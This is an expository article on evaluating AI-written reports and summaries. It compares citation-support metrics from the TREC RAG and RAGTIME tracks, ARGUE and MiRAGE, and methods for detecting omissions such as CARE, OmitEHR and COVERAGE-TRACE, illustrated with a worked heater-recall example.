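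In *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports*, Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues (2024) instead have an assessor decide which sentences need citations. They exempt introductions, background that repeats the request, and sentences that summarize other cited sentences. Upadhyay and colleagues print a sample answer to the 2025 RAG track's request about sports that shows why this judgment is needed. Four of its 13 sentences have no citations, so its citation recall cannot exceed 9/13, or 0.69, if every sentence counts. One of the four is a general opening that an assessor could exempt, but another states that Black women are underrepresented in sports such as field hockey and golf, which needs a source.

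### TREC's weighted scores

For the 2024 RAG track, NIST assessors compared sentences from 45 runs with the passages they cited. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, describe the scoring. Full support earns 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0. A sentence without a citation automatically counts as having no support. The scores for an answer are:

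weighted precision = total weight / sentences with a citation

weighted recall = total weight / all sentences

In the heater summary, A and X score 1 each, C scores 0.5 and G scores 0. Weighted precision is 2.5/3, or 0.83, and weighted recall is 2.5/4, or 0.625. ALCE's scores are lower (0.67 and 0.50) because it gives no credit for partial support.

Precision normally divides by the number of citations. Here, that number equals the number of sentences with a citation, because assessors judged only the first passage each sentence cited. Systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, and NIST lacked the resources to have people read them all. Thakur and colleagues chose to cover more topics rather than have every citation judged on a few.

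Because of this choice, precision and recall are identical if every sentence has a citation. Otherwise, recall is precision multiplied by the share of sentences that have one. One run in 2025 had a precision of 0.51 and a recall of 0.31, so roughly 40% of its sentences had no citation. Precision is meant to penalize excessive citation, but here a system could add 19 irrelevant passages after a good one without lowering its score. The metrics also do not give credit for joint support, so the sentence about the recall and the refunds would get half credit, although its two citations together support all of it.

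Assessors and GPT-4o labelled the same 6,742 pairs of sentences and passages on 22 topics and agreed on 56% of them. The assessors found no support in 35% of the pairs, and GPT-4o in only 18%. GPT-4o was therefore more lenient than the assessors when judging citations, although it had been stricter when matching answers to fact lists.

On another 14 topics, the assessors saw GPT-4o's label before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Anchoring may explain some of that increase. In both conditions, the runs ranked similarly under the two sets of labels, with a Kendall's tau of at least 0.79.

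An independent judge reviewed 537 of the disagreements between assessors and GPT-4o, and sided with GPT-4o on about half of them and with the assessor on about a third. Thakur and colleagues found that assessors sometimes overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. One assessor found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. GPT-4o made other mistakes, such as labeling a passage as partial support when it only shared the sentence's theme. With one extra judge, the study cannot settle who is more accurate, but it shows that a single assessor's labels are an unreliable standard for individual sentences.

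### Support and coverage in 2025

The 2025 RAG track used the same rules, with GPT-OSS 120B as the automatic judge. Based on the NIST assessors' judgments, weighted recall ranged from under 0.1 to 0.84, with a median of about 0.4. Scores based on GPT-OSS's judgments were again higher, with a median of about 0.55. Judging only the first citation may explain some of the low scores, because the requests were complex and a sentence that combined several documents could not get full credit.

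The assessors also measured how many vital units 20 of these runs covered. The table shows six of them.

| Run | Weighted recall (assessors) | Weighted recall (GPT-OSS) | Vital units covered (assessors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.58 | 0.37 |
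| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

Of the 20 runs, the one with the best citations covered the fewest vital units. Judging by its name, it took its text from documents rather than from a language model, much like the copied search results in ALCE. Kun-Third covered the most vital units, but its weighted recall was slightly below the median.

Across the 20 runs, how well a system cites its sources is almost unrelated to how much essential information it includes, with a Kendall's tau of about -0.05 between weighted recall and vital coverage. KG-AG-1 therefore does not reflect a general tendency for poor citations to go with good coverage. The tau is approximate because the support scores cover 17 requests and the coverage scores cover 22.

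### Counting only facts with correct citations

An evaluator can combine citations and coverage in one score by first listing the facts a text should contain. *Towards Verifiable Generation* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2023) does this for 1,085 questions about people's lives. Systems answered using Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples such as "Oscar Hertwig, doctoral advisor, Ernst Haeckel". Each question has a "minimum knowledge set", the smallest set of triples needed to answer it, which averages 6.8 triples. Li and colleagues define citation recall as the share of this set that the answer correctly cites. The set for a question about Oscar Hertwig and his brother Richard has five triples, so an answer that correctly cites three of them scores 0.6. Unlike ALCE's citation recall, this score drops when an answer leaves out a needed fact.

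However, the score depends on the quality of the set. A program built each set by adding Wikidata facts one at a time to a short biography, and a language model then wrote questions that the biography would answer. Annotators checked 50 entries and rated the sets' relevance at 0.84 out of 1 for detailed questions and 0.73 for more natural ones. The Hertwig set includes Haeckel twice, as Oscar's doctoral advisor and as his teacher. The score also does not test whether a sentence agrees with the triple it cites, which Li and colleagues measure separately.

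ARGUE, the framework by Mayfield and colleagues that Auto-ARGUE automates, links facts to sentences through a list of questions and answers, like the NeuCLIR track's. A report gets credit for a fact only if one of its sentences answers the corresponding question and cites a document that supports that sentence. In the heater summary, A passes, but C fails because its citation only partly supports it, and G fails because it has no citation. Coverage therefore drops from 3/8 to 1/8. X has a good citation but doesn't count towards coverage because it is not on the list.

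ARGUE scores X separately, as part of the share of sentences with proper support. Mayfield and colleagues recommend against penalizing a well-cited sentence that matches nothing on the assessor's list, because another assessor might have included its content.

Such a strict rule makes sense because language models retain a great deal from training, so a report may contain correct facts that appear in none of the documents. A reader cannot check such a fact and may not be able to tell it from an invention. A fact without a usable source may also be worth little to an analyst who has to defend every statement in a report.

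The rule is too harsh for finding omissions. Readers of the heater summary learn about the twelve fires and the two factories, but a coverage of 1/8 makes these facts look missing when only their citations need work. It is better to report both 3/8, for the facts the summary states, and 1/8, for those it also supports with citations. An editor can then see that five facts need adding and two need better citations.

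The harshness of the rule also depends on what counts as support. In RAGTIME, the TREC track on multilingual reports, Lawrie and colleagues apply a very strict form of it, counting a sentence as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it on its own. The table compares this standard with ALCE's citation recall and the TREC RAG track's weights, assuming the judges make no mistakes.

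| Sentence and its citations | ALCE | RAG track | RAGTIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall and refunds, with one document for each | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Recall only, with the official notice and then an irrelevant story | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Recall only, with the irrelevant story and then the notice | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Twelve fires, with a story that gives no number | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

RAGTIME's rule makes sense if readers are likely to open only one of the documents and expect to find the whole statement there. But it gives no credit to a sentence that combines two documents, and combining documents is much of a report's purpose. Under the joint rule, the sentence about the recall and the refunds would lose credit for two facts on the list that a reader could verify.

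Errors in support labels also affect coverage scores, because a wrong "not supported" label can remove a fact that the report stated and cited correctly. In RAGTIME, 25,032 sentence-document pairs needed labels, but assessors labelled only 17,071 because of an error in assigning the work. GPT-5 Mini labelled the other 7,961. Its precision and recall were both about 0.81 on a balanced sample of 1,000 pairs with human labels.

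### Scoring claims instead of sentences

Martin, Walden and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Through the MIRAGE*, object that scoring whole sentences penalizes sentences that contain several claims. Suppose the summary stated "Owners should stop using the heater, which two factories made" and cited a safety notice that does not mention the factories. The notice does not fully support the sentence, so under the joint rule the summary gets no credit for the safety instruction. Splitting the sentence in two would earn that credit without giving the reader any new information. A system trained on such a score would probably learn to write choppy sentences.

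Their evaluator, MiRAGE, splits the text into claims and gives each one the citations of its original sentence. It has two citation scores:

- Citation precision is the share of the text's claims that their cited documents support.
- Citation recall is the share of claims on the reference list that the text states in a sentence citing a document that contains them.

The sentence about the safety instruction and the factories contains two claims, and the notice supports only the first, so the sentence's citation precision is 1/2. The safety instruction counts toward recall because the sentence states it and the notice contains it, but the claim about the factories does not count. In the original heater summary, each sentence contains only one fact, so MiRAGE gives the same citation recall as ARGUE, 1/8.

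MiRAGE's citation recall thus uses the fact list as its denominator, although it has the same name as ALCE's score. It still requires a source for each fact, but a fact no longer loses credit because of something else in its sentence. It is therefore a better choice than the sentence-level rule for most reports, but it depends on splitting sentences correctly. If a program split "twelve fires" into "there were fires" and "there were twelve", the story without a number would support one of the two claims, and citation precision for C would rise from 0 to 1/2.

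Martin and colleagues compared automatic scores with human judgements of citation support on RAGTIME. MiRAGE's citation precision matched the human judges' ranking of the runs more closely than ARGUE's automatic version did (tau of 0.79 versus 0.66). The result favours scoring claims, but it concerns precision, so it does not show that MiRAGE's citation recall is equally reliable.

In a smaller test with articles about videos, people's judgements of whether the videos supported the articles' claims correlated only weakly with other people's ratings of overall quality (average tau 0.12). Ratings of overall quality therefore can't replace checking the claims against their sources.

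### Finding missing sources

An evaluator can test whether a machine-written literature review overlooks important studies by measuring source recall, the share of the sources in an expert's review that the machine-written review also cites. The denominator is the number of sources in the expert's review, so a short machine-written review with a few perfect citations scores poorly.

Mayfield and colleagues allow for something similar in ARGUE. An evaluation can require only one citation per sentence or, to measure completeness, all the valid and important ones. Assessors can also ask whether a talented author in the field would have included a given citation. This question only measures the quality of citations already in the report, so finding missing ones requires a list of the sources it should have cited.

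Such a list can be much longer than a reader needs. Mayfield and colleagues print a sample report for the request about *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame*. Its five sentences cite 13 different documents, many of which repeat the same facts. According to its own citations, one document supports four of the sentences and another supports the fifth. A reader would lose nothing if the report cited only those two documents. Its citation recall would be 1.0, but its source recall would be 2/13, or 0.15.

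News stories about the same event can often replace each other, but scientific studies usually cannot. Even when two trials of a drug reach the same conclusion, a reader needs both to judge how strong the evidence is. Source recall is therefore more useful for literature reviews than for news reports. But a review could cite every important trial without reporting what they found, so an evaluator also needs a list of findings.

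An expert's bibliography is also one person's selection, like a single model summary. Evaluators could compare several reviews and give more weight to sources that more experts cite, as the pyramid method does with facts. But this would favour famous papers, and a recent study that contradicts them might get little or no weight.

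## Detecting omissions from the source text without a list

The methods described so far compare a text with a list of facts or sources it should contain. A hospital that drafts a summary for every patient it discharges has no such list, and making one could take as long as writing the summary by hand. Some researchers therefore build detectors that use only the source and the summary to flag source content the summary should have covered.

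### Test data with known omissions

To test a detector, researchers need summaries whose omissions they already know. The most direct way to get them is to have people read a source and a machine-written summary and mark what is missing. Two clinicians did this for Bedi and colleagues on 46 medical documents. The labels mark a real system's mistakes, and qualified people judged their importance. But reading is slow, so the collections are small, and when only one clinician marked a sentence, no detector can agree with both.

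Researchers can get far more labels by inferring omissions from a summary that a person has already written. Zou, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization*, did this for chats, emails, meetings and customer service conversations. They had several small language models of the time summarize each dialogue, and a program then labelled the omissions in three steps:

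1. It found the utterances that shared the most words with the human summary, and those that shared the most with the machine summary.
2. It labelled an utterance as omitted if it was only in the first group. If the utterance was in both groups, the program labelled it as omitted when the human summary used one of its words and the machine summary did not.
3. If several utterances had the same missing words, it kept only the first.

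In one chat, Adam and Karen worry about their friend May, who seems depressed. The human summary mentions that Karen will ask a friend who is a psychologist for advice, while the machine summary mentions only a friend. The program therefore labels the utterance about the psychologist as omitted. The machine summary also reports that May refuses to see a specialist, which the human summary leaves out. Many readers would consider that fact more important, but the program uses the human summary as the standard, so it cannot flag anything missing from it. The program also depends on exact wording, so it could label an omission in a summary that called Adam "anxious" instead of "worried".

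Three annotators checked the labels for 1,000 summaries and accepted 95% of them on average, so the program usually gave sensible results. However, human summaries are not always a good standard. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, 56% of discrepancies were missing facts. The audit was strict, since a concise note can properly leave out some facts, but labels inferred from such notes have the same gaps as the notes.

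A third kind of test deletes a known fact from a complete text, so the researcher knows exactly what is missing without needing anyone's opinion. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) uses the simplest form. It removes about a tenth of the lines from poems, number sequences and records of code changes, then gives a model the original and the shortened text and asks for the missing lines.

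The 80 pairs of meeting summaries built by Karkehabadi and colleagues are closer to real summaries. A small edit removes the chosen fact from one version, for example by changing "nearly three quarters of primary schools" to "a large share of primary schools". Some pairs are less convincing, such as one that replaces "the internet" with "online access", which few readers would call an omission. An automated check found construction defects in 12 of the 80 pairs, but excluding them barely changed the results.

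Deleting a fact from a realistic document is difficult. Fox and colleagues built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a correct version and one containing a single error. The error is a removed fact in 298 pairs and an added or altered fact in the other 202. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note. The researchers tried to remove every trace of a fact from 126 notes, but a panel of models accepted only 71 of the results. Most of the others failed because the fact remained elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally.

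Researchers can delete facts to test whether a detector finds a particular gap. Because they choose what to delete, the test can't show whether the detector finds the gaps that real systems leave.

### Asking a model what is missing

The simplest detector is an LLM that receives the source and the summary and judges whether anything important is missing. Researchers often evaluate such detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a higher omission score to a randomly chosen text with an omission than to a randomly chosen text without one, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

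Suppose a detector gives scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 to three heater summaries that omit the thermostat, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two that mention it. Pairing each summary in the first group with each in the second makes six pairs. The summary that omits the thermostat scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC does not depend on how common omissions are, so a detector with a good AUROC can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 10 of 100 source sentences are omissions, and a detector flags 80% of those and 20% of the rest. It produces 8 correct flags and 18 false ones.

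The models that Fu and colleagues tested in 2025 were bad at finding deleted lines, although a short program could solve the task by comparing the two versions. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71 out of 100, and GPT-4o had 42. Finding added text was much easier. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from *Harry Potter* into poems, three models each reached an F1 of about 99.5. The same models scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 on poems with missing lines.

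Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism these models use to look up relevant parts of a text, because a gap contains nothing to look up. Placing a visible marker at each gap raised the average F1 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9 to 83.3, and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because a marker also shows where the missing lines were.

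Current models are much stronger and may do far better on this test. But Fu and colleagues warn that even solving it would not show that a model can handle omissions in general. A summary rewords and condenses its source, so most source sentences are literally missing from it, and the model has to work out which of them matter.

Fox and colleagues tested LLM judges on this harder task. A judge read a consultation transcript and a clinical note, without seeing the correct version of the note. The researchers measured how often the judge scored the flawed note lower than the correct version, counting ties as half. They also counted how many flawed and correct notes the judge flagged. The table shows four of the eight designs.

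| What the judge did | Correct twin preferred, added or altered fact | Correct twin preferred, omitted fact | Notes with an omission flagged | Correct notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked faithfulness, yes or no | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Checked faithfulness and completeness, yes or no | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Same, with a score from 0 to 10 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
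| Same, combining eight scores | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

When asked about completeness, the yes-or-no judge flagged far more notes, but it flagged correct notes almost as often as incomplete ones. None of the eight designs had an AUROC above 0.575 for omissions. A judge from another model family did somewhat better and flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes with few false alarms, but it too was much better at finding added or altered facts than omissions.

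People may be no worse at catching omissions than wrong statements. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study of draft messages to patients, in which physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, whether these were omissions or wrong statements. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

Fox and colleagues got better results by having a model first list the facts in the transcript, as other systems do with documents, and then check whether the note contained each one. A pipeline with separate calls for these steps flagged 24.6% of the incomplete notes and 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt describing the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. About a third of the improvement came from having a list of facts, and the rest from checking them one at a time.

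The single prompt also needed a reasoning budget and a longer limit on the model's answer. Without them, it preferred the correct twin of an incomplete note only 55% of the time. The eight designs in the main comparison all ran without them too, so their results probably understate what a model can do under looser limits. But even the better methods missed most of the deleted facts, and they failed on facts that the note still stated elsewhere.

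### Detectors that don't judge importance

Some detectors only test coverage. EmbedKDECheck (2025), designed for medical summaries, turns pieces of the source and the summary into vectors, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses kernel density estimation, a statistical method for measuring how crowded each region is, to find source passages with little summary content near them. This takes little computation, but as Lin and colleagues point out, it ignores clinical importance. In the heater example, the method would treat a missing passage about the colour of the casing the same as a missing instruction to stop using the heater.

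Karkehabadi and colleagues ran their own version of EmbedKDECheck on their 80 pairs of summaries, and its AUROC was 0.501, the same as guessing. The pairs are an unusually hard test for this method because the two summaries in each pair differ by only a few words, so their vectors are probably almost identical. The result does not show how well the original EmbedKDECheck would detect that a whole subject is missing.

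COVERAGE-TRACE, the method that Karkehabadi and colleagues propose, changes the source instead of searching the summary. It works in four steps:

1. Someone specifies a fact in the source, such as "twelve fires".
2. A language model calculates how likely the finished summary is, word by word, given the original source.
3. The evaluator changes the fact in the source, for example to "twenty fires", and the model calculates the likelihood of the same summary again.
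4. The evaluator subtracts the second result from the first. A large drop suggests that the summary contains the fact, while a small one suggests that it omits it.

If S is the summary, X the original source and X′ the altered one, the drop is

Δ = average log-probability of S given X − average log-probability of S given X′

The method averages the drop in likelihood over the summary's tokens so that long summaries don't automatically have larger drops. If the source is changed to report twenty fires, the sentence "Owners reported twelve fires" should become much less likely, while a summary that never mentions fires should be about as likely as before. Because the result can depend on the replacement, the full method averages the drop over up to three replacements.

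The table shows the AUROC with four scoring models.

| Scoring model | One replacement | Up to three replacements | Adjusted for harmless rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 0.779 | 0.825 | 0.610 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.756 | 0.802 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.764 | 0.591 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.764 | 0.814 | 0.624 |

Two controls suggest the method responds to the right part of the source. Using replacements meant for other examples lowered the AUROC to 0.53–0.55, and deleting an unrelated passage gave about 0.5. Deleting the specified fact worked about as well as replacing it once, so carefully chosen replacements may not be necessary.

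A summary often copies words from its source, so changing those words in the source can make the summary less likely even if the meaning stays the same. To measure this effect, Karkehabadi and colleagues also reworded each fact without changing its meaning and subtracted the resulting drop in likelihood. On the 76 pairs with a usable rewording, the AUROC fell to between 0.591 and 0.624 (last column), which is most fairly compared with the column for one replacement. Much of the original result therefore seems to come from shared wording, and a summary that paraphrases freely could appear to omit facts it contains.

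The method worked best on quantities (AUROC 0.888 on 20 pairs) and less well on the reasons for decisions (0.719 on 24 pairs). It needs the probability of each word in a given text, which not every model provider offers.

The larger problem is that someone must tell COVERAGE-TRACE which fact to test. Like matching, it can't detect that the thermostat is missing unless the thermostat is on a list. Once the evaluator has named the fact, a current LLM can probably tell directly whether the summary states it. The tests did not include a current LLM as a judge, since the other methods all used small models.

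### Estimating importance

To find omissions without a list, a detector has to estimate how important each piece of the source is. *Extrinsically-Focused Evaluation of Omissions in Medical Summarization* (2023) introduced MED-OMIT, which estimates importance by simulating a diagnosis. A model extracts facts from a doctor-patient conversation and checks which ones a machine-written note leaves out. It then estimates how much each missing fact would affect the set of illnesses that could explain the patient's symptoms.

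This gives importance a concrete meaning, and the paper reports that the weights are consistent with medical experts' judgments. But a fact can matter without changing the diagnosis. For example, a patient's discharge plan should depend on whether they have someone at home to help after an operation.

In CARE, the system by Bedi and colleagues, GPT-5-mini rates every source sentence five times as essential, relevant or not relevant, and five times as covered, partly covered or omitted by the summary. The system averages the ratings into an importance score and a non-coverage score, both between 0 and 1, and flags a sentence if both scores reach their thresholds.

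CARE differs from other methods in how it chooses its thresholds. First, GPT-5 labels the errors in a set of calibration documents, using a human summary as a guide to what is important. CARE then picks thresholds that keep the rate of missed errors below a target on new documents of the same kind. This works even if the scores are poor, although poor scores lead to more flags.

For hallucinations, CARE uses conformal risk control. A single threshold determines which summary sentences it flags as unsupported, and a higher threshold means more flags. Suppose n calibration documents are available, and at a given threshold m of them contain a hallucination that the system failed to flag. CARE chooses the lowest threshold for which

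(m + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the highest acceptable rate. With 99 documents and a target of 15%, m can be at most 14. The extra 1 in the numerator treats the next document as a failure, which makes the guarantee valid for a new document and not just for the calibration set. The guarantee is an average over all documents and does not apply to each one separately.

This method doesn't work for omissions because CARE has to choose two thresholds together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance threshold and then added a coverage filter, the filter removed many real omissions. The system then missed 19% to 50% of the omissions in an average document, depending on the dataset, although the target was 15%.

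CARE therefore handles omissions with a related method, Learn-Then-Test. It lists 441 pairs of thresholds in advance, ordered roughly from those that flag the most sentences to those that flag the fewest. For each pair in order, it tests whether the calibration documents provide strong enough evidence that the average share of missed omissions is at most 15%. It stops at the first pair that fails and uses the passing pair that flags the fewest sentences. The procedure has at least a 95% chance of meeting the 15% target. It needs at least 19 calibration documents, because even missing no omissions in 18 documents would not be strong enough evidence.

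The table shows how this worked on new documents, with GPT-5's labels as the standard.

| Documents | Source sentences flagged | Omissions missed, average per document | Documents with at least one missed omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor-patient conversations | 29% | 5.7% | 12% |
| Radiology reports | 26% | 2.0% | 3% |
| Hospital stays | 62% | 10.4% | 63% |
| Discharge summaries from many notes | 66% | 9.1% | 94% |
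| Biomedical articles | 72% | 7.4% | 56% |

CARE met its target everywhere, but on long documents it did so by flagging most of the source. For the discharge summaries, a reviewer would have to read an average of 236 flagged sentences out of about 359, which is not much quicker than reading everything. About 84% of those flags were correct by GPT-5's labels, because GPT-5 had marked so many sentences as omissions. On the doctor-patient conversations, only about a third of the flags were correct.

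The guarantee also depends on the quality of the labels. When Bedi and colleagues used clinicians' labels for the doctor-patient conversations instead, CARE missed 6.7% of the omissions according to one clinician and 21.0% according to the other. With only 15 documents, neither figure is precise, but the second is above the 15% target. Bedi and colleagues recommend recalibrating the system for each new setting, which a hospital can do with its own clinicians' labels.

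In a small trial, three clinicians carried out 75 reviews, about half of them with CARE's flags. Without the flags, they found 50.4% of the omissions on average. With the flags, they highlighted 60.3% themselves, an increase that could be due to chance. The share that was either flagged or found by the clinician was 79.0%, but this includes flagged omissions that the clinician ignored. Reviews took about 11 minutes either way, and the edited summaries improved by similar amounts on an automatic check. The trial suggests that flags can draw attention to missing facts, but it does not yet show that they lead to better summaries.

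### Learning importance from past summaries

Hospitals have decades of clinicians' summaries, which show what they consider worth including. OmitEHR, by Lin and colleagues, uses these summaries to learn which parts of a patient's record are salient.

Lin and colleagues collected the notes from 5,000 hospital admissions, containing 2.9 million sentences, and the clinician's account of each stay. GPT-5-mini labelled every sentence by whether the clinician's account stated it directly, reflected it indirectly or did not reflect it. The labelling cost about $680. They then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels from the sentence, its place in the record and how often it was repeated.

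For a new summary, OmitEHR works as follows:

1. The small model scores every sentence in the patient's notes by how likely a clinician would be to include its content.
2. The system keeps the 100 highest-scoring sentences, after removing exact duplicates.
3. An LLM checks whether the new summary covers each of the 100.
4. The system flags the sentences that the summary does not cover, starting with the most salient.

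Because the LLM checks only 100 sentences, the cost hardly depends on the length of the record. Screening one summary took less than 20 seconds and cost between 3 and 13 cents, depending on the LLM. Also having the LLM rate every sentence for importance would have cost about six times as much.

Lin and colleagues compared OmitEHR with a pipeline in which GPT-5-mini rated how important the sentences were. Both pipelines used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check coverage. The 250 candidate omissions discussed earlier were OmitEHR's top ten flags for each of 25 summaries. The same two clinicians also reviewed the GPT-5-mini pipeline's top ten.

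| Average per summary, out of ten flags | OmitEHR | LLM pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 2.84 | 0.68 |

OmitEHR's lead is much larger under the stricter standard, which suggests that its flags were more often clear omissions rather than matters of taste. Its lead came from the later flags. When only the top flag is counted, 48% of OmitEHR's flags were confirmed by at least one clinician, compared with 52% of the LLM pipeline's.

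Other results are less favourable to the learned model. On 300 sentences that clinicians had labelled by whether a past summary included them, the LLM's importance ratings had an AUROC of 0.857 and OmitEHR's had 0.820. The difference could be due to chance, but the result doesn't suggest that OmitEHR is better at predicting what clinicians include. The main arguments for OmitEHR are therefore the review of 25 summaries and its lower cost.

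Both pipelines had more trouble judging importance than coverage. Clinicians most often rejected a flag because the information did not matter enough, and less often because the summary already contained it. Because OmitEHR learns from past summaries, it also picks up clinicians' habits along with their judgment. It will tend to give a low rank to information they routinely leave out, even if the next doctor needs it.

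### Omissions that no detector flags

The clinicians who reviewed OmitEHR's output judged only the sentences it had flagged, so their verdicts measure its precision but not how many omissions it missed. Finding 5.64 omissions in a summary would be a good result if there were eight in total, but only about one in seven if there were forty, and the clinicians' verdicts are consistent with either total.

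The comparison between the two pipelines is still useful. Both worked on the same summaries, so OmitEHR's higher number of confirmed flags probably means it found a larger share of the omissions. The comparison is approximate because the system removed only identical sentences, so two differently worded sentences about the same missing event could count as two omissions.

OmitEHR's design means it will miss some omissions. On average, the 100 top-ranked sentences it checked included only 52% of the sentences that GPT-5-mini had linked to the clinician's summary. Many of the rest may have repeated the same information, but OmitEHR can't flag a fact that appears only outside the top 100. It also doesn't flag sentences that are indirectly related to the summary, even if they add a value or date that the summary lacks. These made up a quarter of the checked sentences. For example, if a summary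 about a heater mentioned fires but not how many, OmitEHR would probably not flag a source sentence that reported twelve fires.

To measure what CARE misses, clinicians would have to read each patient's full record, about 580 sentences per admission, before seeing any flags. Lin and colleagues did not have the budget for this. CARE includes an estimate of what it misses, but the estimate depends on GPT-5's labels. When clinicians' labels were used instead, some figures were similar and others were much higher.

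Testing is easier with deliberately deleted facts, because the number of omissions is known. Fox and colleagues' methods that first listed the facts and then checked them found about 25% and 37% of the incomplete notes. On notes not used in any tuning, the pipeline found 20.6%. These figures apply to facts the researchers chose to delete, and a real summarizer may omit facts that are easier or harder to notice.

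There is some evidence that the omissions of good summarizers are harder to find. Zou and colleagues trained detectors on their labelled dialogues, and the best had F1 scores of 41 to 51 out of 100, depending on the type of dialogue. On everyday chats, one of these detectors scored 56 on summaries from the weakest model but only 38 on those from one of the strongest. Fu and colleagues similarly found that models were worse at detecting missing lines when fewer were missing. Both studies used models that are now old, but the pattern is plausible because a capable summarizer includes the obvious facts and tends to omit only those whose importance is harder to recognize. Developers therefore need to retest a detector whenever they change the summarizer, using its actual output and at least a few sources that someone has read in full.

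## Checking automatic coverage scores against human scores

Software can now write a fact list and match a report to it without human help. To check the resulting scores, researchers have people score the same reports by hand. They can then compare how the two methods rank systems on average, how they rank systems on a single topic, and how high the scores are. Automatic scores can match human scores well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Suppose people and a machine both score two systems, P and Q, on the heater request and on one other request.

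| | Heater | Other request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, scored by hand | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| P, scored by machine | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Q, scored by hand | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Q, scored by machine | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The automatic scores correctly rank P above Q on average, so someone could use them to choose the better system. But they overstate both averages by 0.10, and they rank the two systems in the wrong order on the heater request, so someone relying on them would misjudge which heater summary leaves out more.

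Most studies report Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings of systems by average score. If there are no ties, (1 − tau) / 2 of all pairs of systems are in opposite order in the two rankings. That is 5% of pairs for a tau of 0.9 and 25% for a tau of 0.5.

### System rankings at TREC 2024

For the 2024 RAG track, Pradeep and colleagues compared human and fully automatic scores for 45 runs on 56 topics. The human scores used lists that assessors had edited or written themselves, and people did the matching. For the automatic scores, models did every step, including selecting the documents. The table shows Kendall's tau between the two rankings.

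| Human lists | Topics | Vital units, strict | All units, strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited by assessors | 36 | 0.887 | 0.901 |
| Edited by assessors, subset | 20 | 0.826 | 0.838 |
| Written by assessors | 20 | 0.727 | 0.758 |

The 45 runs make 990 pairs. On strict vital recall, the automatic and human scores ranked about 56 pairs in opposite orders when assessors had edited the lists, and about 135 when assessors had written them. Pradeep and colleagues note that information retrieval researchers would normally accept a tau of 0.887 as validating a metric.

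The handwritten lists covered fewer topics, which makes the averages less stable. Cutting the edited lists to 20 topics (second row of the table) lowered tau from 0.887 to 0.826, so the number of topics explains about 0.06 of the 0.16 difference.

Anchoring may explain some of the rest, because assessors edited drafts that came from the same model and prompts as the automatic lists. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which people who saw a model's answer first were more likely to agree with it, even when it was wrong.

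The 2024 results can't show how much anchoring there was, because assessors edited lists for one set of topics and wrote them for another. A direct test would have two groups of assessors make lists for the same topics, with only one group seeing drafts. Dietz and colleagues also suggest planting errors in a model's output to see whether people catch them. For a fact list, the organizers could delete a fact from a draft, such as the instruction to stop using the heater, and count how many editors put it back. Without such a test, 0.727 is the safer estimate of how well automatic scores agree with people working independently, even though it comes from only 20 topics.

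### Why scores for single reports are noisy

Agreement on single topics was much lower. Pradeep and colleagues calculated tau separately for each topic, and the averages ranged from 0.360 to 0.539 depending on the type of list and whether they counted all units or only vital ones. On a typical topic, the automatic scores therefore put roughly a quarter to a third of the pairs in the wrong order. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the fully automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

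Much of the disagreement came from the lists. When GPT-4o matched answers to the edited lists instead of its own, the average tau within topics rose from 0.490 to 0.662 for strict vital recall. Tau also rose, from 0.328 to 0.599, when each combination of topic and run counted as a separate case. An evaluator with limited assessor time should therefore use it on the lists first, because an assessor edits each list only once but would have to match every new answer to it.

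Lists matter so much on single topics because they are short. One can think of a list as a sample of the facts that a reasonable assessor might have chosen. Suppose a report covers 8 of 16 units, so its coverage p is 0.5. If the units are independent, the standard error, which measures how much the score would typically vary with a different sample of n units, is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.5 × 0.5 / 16) = 0.125

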